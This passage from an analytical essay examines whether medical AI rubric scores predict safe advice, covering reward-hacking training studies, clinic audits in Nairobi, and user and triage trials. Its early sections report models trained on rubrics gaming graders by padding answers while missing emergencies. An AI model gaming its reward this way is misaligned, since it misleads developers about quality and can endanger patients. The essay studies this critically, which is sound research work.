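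All these judges were language models rather than clinicians. The researchers also trained only once per setting, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs.

### Two physician-written scores that move apart

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a larger reversal and investigates its cause further. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, for 300 steps and repeated the training with three random seeds. They measured two HealthBench scores. Coverage, the ordinary score, is based on the criteria written for each conversation. The consensus score is based on HealthBench's 34 recurring criteria, which assess whether an answer handles the main decision well for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

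Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the consensus score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model twice the size, the consensus score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Physicians wrote both sets of criteria and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, so neither the authorship nor the grader can explain why one score rose and the other fell. Developers normally publish coverage, so a published gain could hide a large loss on the criteria about the main decision.

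The trained model's reply to the message "My baby has a fever" shows what went wrong. Under the two consensus criteria that apply, the reply should recommend care with suitable urgency, without burying the referral in text, and should either ask for the missing facts or explain what to do in the likely scenarios. The baby's age is an obvious missing fact, because a fever in a newborn is an emergency. The reply was 10,890 characters long, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro marked both criteria as unmet.

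The judges also compared answers without using a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna chose it in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time. Each row except the one for the untrained model shows the average of three training runs.

| Training | Consensus score | Coverage |
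|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Ordinary sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with triple weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum, with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

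Answer length probably causes some of the damage, but it can't account for all of it. Cutting the long answers by 42% barely helped, though that test isn't conclusive on its own because the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, against 3,000 for the untrained model. Better evidence comes from a version of the grouped training that gave partial credit, which produced answers almost as long as those from ordinary training but had a consensus score ten points higher.

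Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either, perhaps because that is far too little in a rubric with 30 criteria. In the car accident rubric, it would raise the warning signs from 4% of the total to about 12%, if nothing else changed. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original version did protect the consensus score, but mostly because the model then learned very little.

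The size of the reversal depends heavily on the judge. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, coverage rose by 5.5 points and the score on the consensus criteria fell by 28.1. With Doubao-lite, which is from the same model family as the training grader, coverage rose by 17.7 and the consensus score fell by 8.2. GPT-5.6-luna graded only the consensus criteria, where the score fell from 33.7 to 14.4. The trained answers did worse on the consensus criteria under all three judges, but "less than half" is not a precise measurement of lost quality.

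The researchers also checked DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' verdicts. On the scale from the earlier comparison of graders, it scored 0.62, slightly below the average physician's 0.65. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, scoring 0.45 against 0.57 for physicians. The trained model's answers are long and elaborate, so clinicians might have judged them less harshly than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did.

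### Grouping the criteria

The remedy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is to give credit for groups of criteria instead of for each criterion separately. A language model sorts the checklist into two to five groups, such as recognizing an emergency or explaining the likely causes. An answer earns a group's points only if it satisfies the whole group. Each group also has a failure clause that removes all its credit for a serious error, such as presenting an urgent problem as routine.

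Leaving the failure clauses aside, let *W* be the combined weight of a group and *q* equal 1 if the answer complies with a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The reward becomes

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

The product is zero if an answer fails any criterion in the group. An answer that meets an easy criterion therefore gets no credit for it if it misses a hard one in the same group.

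For the father, we could put the hospital referral, the fluids and the food in one group worth 17 points, and the question about how long he has been ill and the follow-up appointment in another worth 8. Reply B's score then drops from 0.60 to 0.32. Adding the referral would raise it by 0.68, compared with 0.40 under the ordinary sum, so training would reward including the referral much more strongly. But Reply A, which contains only the referral, drops to zero. Grouping favours answers that are both complete and right about the emergency, but it can unfairly penalise a short answer that gets the one vital thing right.

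In the experiment, training with the grouped rubric produced a consensus score of 36.8, compared with 26.0 for ordinary training, and coverage of 35.0, compared with 32.1. The consensus score was still below the untrained model's 54.1. Because credit adds up across groups, the model can still raise its score by adding material, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters. Judges without a rubric disagreed on whether this training had helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the grouped model's answers to the untrained model's in about two-thirds of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

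The Scale AI researchers attribute the reversal mainly to missing penalties, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to summing the criteria. Both causes probably contribute. Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost consensus score, which is good evidence that summing matters. Adding one criterion to the rewritten groups, that the answer stay in scope and suit the person, raised the score further, to 43.1. This is consistent with missing requirements also contributing, although the new criterion closely resembles the consensus criteria used for the test.

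Generous grading may explain part of the rest. Before training, Doubao-lite passed an answer that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on 27.5% of the positively weighted physician criteria. After training, this rose to about 45%. We would expect this if training had moved the answers towards ones that the grader's model family wrongly passes, or if DeepSeek-V4-Pro were too strict with long answers.

Using rubrics in training doesn't have to cause this damage. The researchers also trained the model to imitate released answers, each with the best rubric score out of six attempts. This raised the consensus score to 66.3, above the untrained model's, and raised the HealthBench score about as much as grouping did. Choosing the best of six answers optimizes for the rubric much less than hundreds of rounds of training do, so the damage may come less from the criteria than from the amount of optimization. However,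 imitation also lowered accuracy on MedQA's exam questions by 5.7 points.

### Who wrote the training rubrics?

In both reward-hacking studies, the medical training rubrics came from the RubricHub collection. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes RubricHub as generating rubrics automatically from reference answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, describe it as pooling criteria from different generators. So physicians apparently didn't write the medical training rubrics in either study.

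The studies give fairly good evidence that a model can score higher on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, without giving answers that other judges prefer. But they don't test training directly on physicians' rubrics. A weighted sum lets a model make up for missing hard criteria by meeting easy ones, whoever writes them, but physicians might include fewer trivial criteria and more penalties.

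Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, come closer to testing this. They collected 7,034 medical questions with pairs of answers, and three physicians chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric, one physician suggested corrections, and a second had to agree to the result. The work took 111 physicians 632 hours, or just over five minutes per question. Physicians therefore edited these rubrics rather quickly, instead of writing them themselves as they did for HealthBench.

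Lyu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-4B on the drafts and, separately, on the edited rubrics.

| Test | Untrained | Draft rubrics | Physician-edited rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 40.6 | 46.9 | 51.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 5.2 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| Medical reasoning | 39.2 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| Medical safety and ethics | 66.1 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| General creative writing | 13.2 | 50.5 | 55.3 |

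The gains are broad and extend to tests outside HealthBench, which is evidence against the view that rubric training only teaches a model to score well on one benchmark. Physician editing improved on the draft rubrics in nearly every area, but not in safety and ethics. Lyu and colleagues explain the better scores by saying that the edited rubrics reduced reward hacking, but their main results don't measure reward hacking separately. The scores also come mostly from language-model judges, which may reward the same thoroughness that the training encouraged.

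The amount of training may matter more than who edited the rubrics. Lyu and colleagues used the same learning rate, number of questions per step and number of answers per question as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but they stopped when performance levelled off, usually within 20 steps, rather than training for 300. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated its experiment with checks every 50 steps, and the consensus score had already fallen from 55.8 to 35.9 at the first check. A short run could well gain most of the benefit before the damage becomes serious, but neither paper shows the consensus score at step 20.

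Lyu and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 write answers to 3,000 HealthBench questions using the rubrics, then trained the small model to imitate those answers. The small model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it showed no sustained improvement on 2,000 other HealthBench questions. Training on a benchmark's own questions can therefore raise a model's score without improving its answers to new ones.

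### Gains without physicians, and clinicians as judges

A model can make a large gain on HealthBench even if physicians had no part in its training rubrics. In *ConRub-Med*, three commercial language models proposed criteria for 5,166 questions, and another model kept only those that all three supported. Zhu and colleagues used these criteria to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 6.3 to 39.0. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models that proposed the criteria, scored 37.7.

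The same two models compare very differently on other tests. On MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical exam questions, GPT-5 Mini scored 45.1 and the trained model 17.0, barely above its 16.6 before training. The trained model also lost 4.6 points on questions about medical research papers and 12.6 on a test of following instructions. It may have become much better at composing an answer, which would be of some use to patients, but it can't have gained much medical knowledge. In a blinded comparison, two medical experts rated the criteria, not the trained model's answers.

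*ConRub-Med* partly fixes the problem of unlisted errors. The grader gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for a wrong claim about the criterion's subject. An answer that explains fluids incorrectly now loses a point, even if nobody anticipated that mistake. Every rubric also includes general checks on factual correctness and appropriateness. However, correct points can still offset wrong claims. Zhu and colleagues note that an answer with two correct points and one wrong claim gets the same average as an answer with one correct point and two omissions. In medicine, the first answer could be far more dangerous.

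The best evidence for rubric-based training comes from clinicians' judgements. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained an agent based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations of up to 60 messages. The reward covered diagnosis, management, screening, communication, documentation and style, with penalties for safety-critical failures. Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained and untrained agents on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained agent overall in 87.6% of cases, for the completeness of its information gathering in 90.7%, and for the appropriateness of its management plan in 75.3%.

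Liévin and colleagues also tested the agents with simulated patients who were difficult or misleading. The share of answers with a good diagnosis score rose from 81% to 88%, and the agent missed 31% fewer red flags (warning signs of serious illness). These results are evidence against the general claim that training on rubrics makes medical answers worse.

Several differences could explain why this training worked better. Gemini 3.5 Flash is far more capable than the models in the reward-hacking studies, so it may have been able to meet the hard criteria instead of compensating with easy ones. The reward also covered a whole consultation and drew on the details of each simulated case. An agent can't easily make up for a wrong diagnosis with general advice if the reward scores diagnosis separately and gives it substantial weight. The agent could also be more thorough in a useful way by asking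 questions, whereas a model that writes a single reply can only add text.

The clinicians' verdicts are much stronger evidence than another language model's preference, but they concern simulated patients, and Google ran the study on its own system. Liévin and colleagues say the agent needs testing with real patients. The study also compares only one trained agent with one untrained one, and its reward isn't a HealthBench-style checklist for a single answer. The study shows that a rubric-based reward can produce consultations that clinicians prefer, but not that a gain on HealthBench would have predicted their preference.

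## What harm turned up when live advice was audited?

Unlike a rubric, an error audit can catch mistakes that nobody listed beforehand. Reviewers read advice that a model gave during real care and record any harm they see. They can also compare the clinician's notes before and after the advice to see whether a mistake reached the patient's record. But an audit's results depend more on the reviewer, because "could this hurt the patient?" is a much looser question than "does the reply mention a hospital?"

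The audits come from Penda Health, a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship but are not physicians. In February 2024, Penda gave the officers a copilot called AI Consult. In the first version, the clinician pressed a button to get a language model's comments on the patient's notes. The second version, from January 2025, reads the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal.

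### Harmful advice that follows the guidelines

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, audited the first version, which by then used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Thirty Kenyan doctors, given half a day of training for the task, reviewed 1,469 records from a random sample of visits between July and September 2024 in which the clinician had asked for comprehensive advice.

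| What the reviewers found | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The advice followed local guidelines, fully or mostly | 1,455 | 99% |
| The clinician's first notes raised a safety concern | 547 | 37% |
| The advice included a harmful recommendation | 115 | 7.8% |
| A harmful recommendation reached the final record, fully or partly | 67 | 4.6% |
| The advice reduced a risk in the first notes, fully or partly | 118 | 8.0% |
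| The clinician changed nothing because of the advice | 917 | 62% |

The paper's abstract describes the risk as "fully mitigated" in all 118 records, but its detailed results count 67 full and 51 partial reductions.

The advice followed the guidelines 99% of the time but was still harmful 7.8% of the time. Only 14 answers failed the guideline question, so even if all 14 were harmful, the reviewers must have judged at least 101 of the 115 harmful answers to be in line with the guidelines.

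The guideline figure is based on the answer as a whole and combines "yes" with "mostly". The harm figure includes any answer that contains something dangerous, even a single bad recommendation. An answer with nine good suggestions and one unsafe drug can therefore count towards both figures.

Guidelines also tend to start from a diagnosis. In the invented case of the confused father, fluids and food are standard advice for mild dehydration. A reviewer could reasonably mark that advice as both mostly in line with the guidelines and harmful, because it misses the emergency. Agweyu and colleagues count an omitted critical diagnosis as a harm and found 37, along with 54 cases of inappropriate medication and 17 incorrect diagnoses. Another 24 answers raised concerns that didn't fit any category on the form, and a fixed list is most likely to miss harms like these.

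The model also made mistakes with real notes that would be hard to anticipate. It read "FGC", a clinician's abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers found invented or inaccurate content of this sort in 3.4% of answers.

The 7.8% figure probably makes the advice sound more dangerous than it was. The reviewers rated 78 of the 115 concerns as minor and 37 as major. When Agweyu and colleagues rechecked the major ones, they found that many were judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment the clinician had already entered, rather than new harmful suggestions from the model.

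One reviewer flagged 10 of the 37 major concerns. Each reviewer read 60 to 120 records, so at the average rate we would expect one person to flag only 1.5 to 3. That reviewer may have been too strict or may have noticed problems that the others missed. The recheck covered only cases already flagged as major, so it could lower the count but not raise it. About 90% of the records had a single reviewer, so the total leaves out any harm that person overlooked.

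The audit found safety concerns in the clinicians' notes almost five times as often as in the advice, and in 137 records the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. A copilot that is sometimes harmful can still make care safer if it prevents more harm than it introduces. The audit can't show whether AI Consult did this, because it had no comparison group without the tool. We also can't subtract the 67 harmful recommendations from the 118 reduced risks to get the net effect, because one missed heart attack outweighs many unnecessary antibiotics.

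### Why Penda's own audit found nothing unsafe

Penda's quality team had already done a smaller audit soon after introducing the tool and found no unsafe advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team scored the advice in 100 random cases from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 cases a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3. The remaining case had too little documentation to score.

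Small samples often miss rare problems, but chance is a very poor explanation here. If 7.8% of answers were harmful and the cases were independent, the probability of finding none in 100 would be

$$(1 - 0.078)^{100} \approx 0.0003$$

or about 1 in 3,000. Using the 99 cases that the team could score barely changes this.

The definition of harm could explain much more of the gap. Penda's team gave one score for the overall value of the advice, with harm at the bottom of the scale. They might have given a useful answer with one questionable drug a 4 or a 3, while the later reviewers would have recorded a safety concern. Suppose Penda's team would have given a 1 only to advice that the later reviewers called a major concern. The rate would then be 2.5%, and the chance of finding no such advice in 99 cases would be about 8%, which is still fairly unlikely but no longer extraordinary.

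Harm rates in other medical studies also depend heavily on the task and the definition of harm. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review of 31 studies, cites one in which 16% of plans for treating bloodstream infections were potentially hazardous. In another study it cites, 71% of sepsis cases got the wrong isolation precautions.

The reviewers also differed. Penda's quality team was judging its own organization's tool, which may have made it more forgiving, but it also knew the clinics and local treatment options well. Penda recruited the later reviewers through an open process, but they assessed harm separately on a detailed form.

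The tool may also have changed between the audits. Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, so some or all of the early cases may have come from an older model. The first version also offered a summary of at most a paragraph, which has less room for a harmful suggestion than comprehensive advice. Agweyu and colleagues included only the comprehensive advice, while Penda's team apparently did not restrict its audit this way. To separate these explanations, one group of reviewers would have to score both sets of cases with the same form.

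Even if we accept Penda's result, the tool could still cause substantial harm. If the true rate of harmful advice were 3%, an audit of 99 cases would still find none about 5% of the time. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean 12,000 visits with harmful advice if clinicians used the tool every time.

### Which advice did clinicians follow?

In the 2024 audit, 58% of the harmful recommendations made it into the final record, at least in part, but clinicians reduced the risk in only 22% of the cases where their first notes contained one. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice.

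The 22% includes 58 visits in which the tool apparently gave no helpful guidance on the risk. Excluding them raises the figure only to about 25%, so they don't explain the difference.

A better explanation may be that good advice took more effort to follow than bad advice. If the model endorses a wrong drug that the clinician has already entered, the drug can stay in the final record without the clinician doing anything. Good advice about the same drug requires the clinician to change the prescription and perhaps correct what they told the patient. Many of the major concerns were endorsements of existing mistakes, so the comparison probably overstates how readily clinicians took up new harmful suggestions.

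These endorsements can still cause harm, because a clinician who is unsure about a prescription may stop checking once the tool's output supports it. Clinicians also sometimes acted on bad advice, and in one case they followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic.

A later review covered the second version of the tool as part of a randomized trial, which Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial randomly assigned Penda's clinicians to work with or without AI Consult. It led to more appropriate treatment plans but no significant reduction in treatment failure. A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts, which the tool shows when it finds a critical problem in the notes.

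| Physicians' rating of the alert | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

91.8% of the alerts were definitely or mostly safe and 4.2% were somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. In 71.6% of cases, the physicians considered the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

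Clinicians must have ignored at least part of the advice in most of those unjustified decisions. They followed only 195 alerts in full, so even if all 195 of the resulting decisions were unjustified, at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from partial or no adherence. Because the alerts were usually sound, clinicians probably made more unjustified decisions by disregarding good advice than by accepting bad advice.

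The 4.2% can't be compared directly with the 7.8% from the earlier audit because the tool had changed and the physicians rated only alerts, whereas the earlier reviewers rated all comprehensive advice. A review of red alerts also misses dangerous cases in which the tool raised no alarm.

Korom and colleagues provide some evidence about those cases in their 2025 study, which compared clinicians with and without the second version and found fewer errors in the group that had it. Independent physicians found a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the tool's last treatment signal was green, meaning it flagged no concerns, and in 68.1% of visits where it was red. The signals are clearly related to the quality of care, but a green signal is far from a guarantee of safe treatment. These percentages include visits in the comparison group, where the tool ran without showing clinicians its signals,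 and the physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error.

### Deaths and safety reports

The 2025 study also examined reports of possible patient harm filed by Penda's staff. There were 12 in about 40,000 visits, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without it. One patient died in each group.

The patient who died in the group without the tool was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat. AI Consult ran silently and produced several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs, but the clinician couldn't see them. The other patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult recommended reassessing the infant's breathing and giving oxygen. This death happened early in the rollout, when red alerts weren't reliably visible, and Korom and colleagues couldn't establish whether the clinician saw them.

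Korom and colleagues consider both deaths potentially preventable with correct use of the tool. That is a reasonable conclusion about the advice, but nobody can know whether the patients would have survived. The infant's death shows that a correct answer does little good if the clinician doesn't see it in time.

In three other reports from the AI group, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer alternative. These reports involved a misdiagnosed peptic ulcer in a child, a drug that was unsafe in the first trimester of pregnancy, and a missed positive test for *H. pylori*, a stomach infection. AI Consult did not introduce a new risk in any of the 12 reports.

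This is not strong evidence that harmful advice is very rare. Staff filed only about one report per 3,300 visits, but reviewers in the 2024 audit found a safety concern in more than a third of the clinicians' first notes. Reports depend on someone noticing a problem and connecting it to the visit. If an unnecessary antibiotic causes a mild rash, or a late diagnosis emerges at another hospital, Penda may never hear of it.

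After reviewers in the 2024 audit flagged harmful advice, Penda's quality team searched follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient who had been hurt by it. This makes obvious, serious injuries less likely, but the search could easily have missed harm that appeared later or elsewhere.

The randomized trial followed patients more actively, with calls after 3 and 14 days. It recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to AI Consult. In an unplanned exploratory analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or were hospitalized. The adjusted odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ranged from 70% lower to 94% higher. The result is therefore compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm.

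According to the trial paper, the trial was too small to detect rare severe events, and detecting modest differences in them would take more than 100,000 patients. The paper also states that finding no difference isn't evidence of equal safety. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, was less cautious in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, where he said that AI "can be integrated safely into real clinical workflows".

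### What an average score hides

Errors this rare barely change an average rubric score. Suppose a model averages 70 out of 100 on a rubric test, and then 2.5% of its answers (the rate of major concerns in the 2024 audit) become so dangerous that they score zero. The average falls by only 1.75 points. That is less than half the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench Professional, so a modest improvement in the other answers would offset it. The real drop would probably be smaller, because an answer with one dangerous recommendation can still earn most of its points.

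Average expert ratings have the same problem. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* cites a Rwandan study in which language models beat local clinicians by 0.7 to 0.9 points on a five-point scale. A model could achieve this large lead on written cases while giving dangerous advice in a small share of them.

Publishing the rate of severe errors next to the average would help, but only if the test is large enough. If a model makes a dangerous mistake in one answer out of 500, there is about a 35% chance that no such mistake will appear in the 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional. In a clinic network with 400,000 visits a year, the same rate would produce about 800 dangerous answers a year.

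The Nairobi audits didn't compare a low-scoring model with a high-scoring one on the same visits, so we can't tell from them whether the rate of harm falls as the rubric score rises. Newer models may well give harmful advice less often. GPT-4o scored about half as high as o3 on HealthBench, and both models are now old.

A rubric score also doesn't measure how clinicians use the advice. In the 2024 audit, about 540 records contained a risk that good advice might have reduced, and clinicians reduced it in 22% of them. If they had done so in 30%, about 43 more patients would have faced a lower risk, with the same advice and rubric score. Halving the harmful advice would have kept about 34 harmful recommendations out of the final records, if clinicians had adopted the rest at the same rate.

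Bad advice can also lead clinicians to ignore good advice later. In interviews for a related study, Penda's clinicians said they lost confidence in AI Consult when its answers didn't fit local practice. Agweyu and colleagues think this is one reason clinicians ignored so many useful recommendations. A grader who marks each answer separately can't detect this effect, because the harm occurs when the clinician disregards a later, good answer.

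## Do people make better decisions when they use a high-scoring model?

The clinicians in Nairobi could examine their patients and rely on their training when the copilot's advice looked wrong. Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a headache usually has neither an examination nor medical training to rely on. A rubric score covers only the chatbot's reply, but the person also has to decide which symptoms to mention, work out which part of the reply matters, and choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor and calling an ambulance.

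### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study of this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

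Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
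|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using any of the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with chatbots, so the chatbots didn't improve people's decisions. The control group also had 1.76 times the odds of listing a relevant condition, which implies that at most about 48% of the group listed one. The chatbots therefore seem to have made people's understanding of their symptoms worse.

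The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they read the full scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Even if every correct answer came from the chatbot, at most about half of the people who saw a relevant condition wrote it down.

Some of the loss began with what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out some necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest other causes.

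The replies were also hard to use. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, which is barely better than picking from the suggestions at random. In one case, two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

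These losses limit how much a better model can help. Suppose a new model named a relevant condition in 79% of conversations instead of 69%, and people still wrote down half of the relevant conditions they saw. Correct final answers would rise by only five percentage points. Getting people to write down about 57% of the old model's relevant suggestions would produce the same gain.

### Did the tests predict these failures?

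Bean and colleagues checked whether two common kinds of test would have warned a developer that users would do poorly. The first test used 236 MedQA exam questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. A model's accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with the accuracy of the people who used it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

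They then had a language model play the patient in place of the participants. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations. They also behaved far too uniformly, choosing the right action either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

For choosing a course of action, the regression coefficients between simulated and real accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. At 0.33, a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated patients was only about 3 points easier for real people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between simulated and real accuracy. These results are a reason to be cautious about the clinicians' favourable verdicts on ResidencyRL, which came from simulated consultations.

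The study didn't include a physician-written rubric. HealthBench might have predicted the failures better than MedQA did, because some of its criteria reward a model for asking about missing context. But HealthBench conversations are also fixed texts, so they can't be used to measure whether users understand the reply or what they do next.

The paper's results allow a rough check of whether the better model helped people more. On its own, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3. When participants used the models, nearly all of that lead disappeared. The paper's test statistics imply that each chatbot group scored within about two points of the control group, so the GPT-4o and Llama 3 groups were less than four points apart. Given sampling error, the true difference could be somewhat larger, but it is very unlikely to be 16 points. The paper tested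 only three models, which is too few to settle whether better models generally help people more.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. Newer ones may well ask better questions and put the important advice first. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine being ill, and people who are really ill might read more carefully or panic. I expect the exact percentages to be out of date, but people still leave out symptoms and overlook advice, and a better model can only partly compensate for that.

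### Doctors with a chatbot

The first trials with physicians had similar results. Bean and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, and the model did not improve their clinical reasoning. In the other study, physicians with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

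These results are now dated. AI assistance has since improved clinicians' plans in both the NOHARM study and the Nairobi trial, but clinicians in both left a lot of good advice unused. Medical training evidently helps people use good advice, but it doesn't remove the gap between a model's performance and its user's.

### Trials with patients

Two trials published in January 2026 tested chatbots with people who had real health concerns. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist and writes a referral report. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

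Specialists spent 3.14 minutes with patients who had used the PreA chatbot alone, compared with 4.41 minutes with patients who hadn't used it. The patients didn't save time, because they had already spent about 3.5 minutes with the chatbot. They found communication easier, rating it 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.44 among patients who hadn't used it. Specialists rated PreA's reports much more useful for coordinating care than the control reports, but the control reports contained only the patient's age and sex.

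Tao and colleagues also compared the specialists' notes across the groups and found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They present this as reassurance that doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot, but it also means the trial found no sign of better decisions, even though experts rated PreA's diagnoses at 4.49 out of 5 and the specialists' own at 2.49. The ratings comparison is unfair to the specialists because many of their notes were blank. With notes that sparse, a real change in what the specialists did could also have gone unrecorded. Still, if a doctor reads a well-rated report for 15 seconds, its main benefit may be saving time.

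Before their trial, Tao and colleagues compared their chatbot, PreA, with a version that they had trained further on recordings of local consultations. On 300 simulated patients, experts gave PreA 4.67 for diagnosis and the other version 2.47. Using only PreA in the trial was sensible for the patients, but it meant the trial did not test whether the 2.2-point gap would have changed anything in the clinic.

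In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the model the same and varied whether users were taught to use it. All 2,113 participants, from 11 Chinese provinces, consulted a chatbot called P&P Care. Half first took short lessons on using it, including how to start and end a conversation. Evaluators read the conversations and scored how well each person understood their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. The gain was twice as large for people aged 40 or over as for younger people.

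Any rubric score for P&P Care would be the same in both groups, so the lessons had an effect that the score doesn't measure. However, the outcome was awareness judged from a conversation, and nobody measured what participants did afterwards. There was also no group without the chatbot, because the areas had too few primary care doctors to provide one. Li and colleagues report that every chatbot response was safe and free of invented content. Given what reviewers found in Nairobi, a perfect record over thousands of replies probably reflects a lenient check at least as much as a flawless model.

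### Does ChatGPT Health recognize emergencies?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for consumers' health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) point out in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that OpenAI developed it alongside HealthBench, which includes emergency cases. ChatGPT Health is therefore a good product to check for a gap between rubric performance and safe advice.

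The researchers tested ChatGPT Health on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. They used 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. Under-triage means choosing a less urgent level than the physicians did.

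ChatGPT Health under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (52%), and Gizmodo reported that it fails to send people with an emergency to the emergency room "most of the time". The 64 responses came from only four cases, covering two conditions. The tool under-triaged in 28 of 32 responses about a severe asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In a further test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets gives an under-triage rate of 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the test includes.

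More worryingly, other results show advice changing for poor reasons. When two levels of urgency were acceptable, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Nearly all of these answers stayed within the range physicians accepted. But the daughter who puts her father's confusion down to tiredness is the kind of user who would add such a remark.

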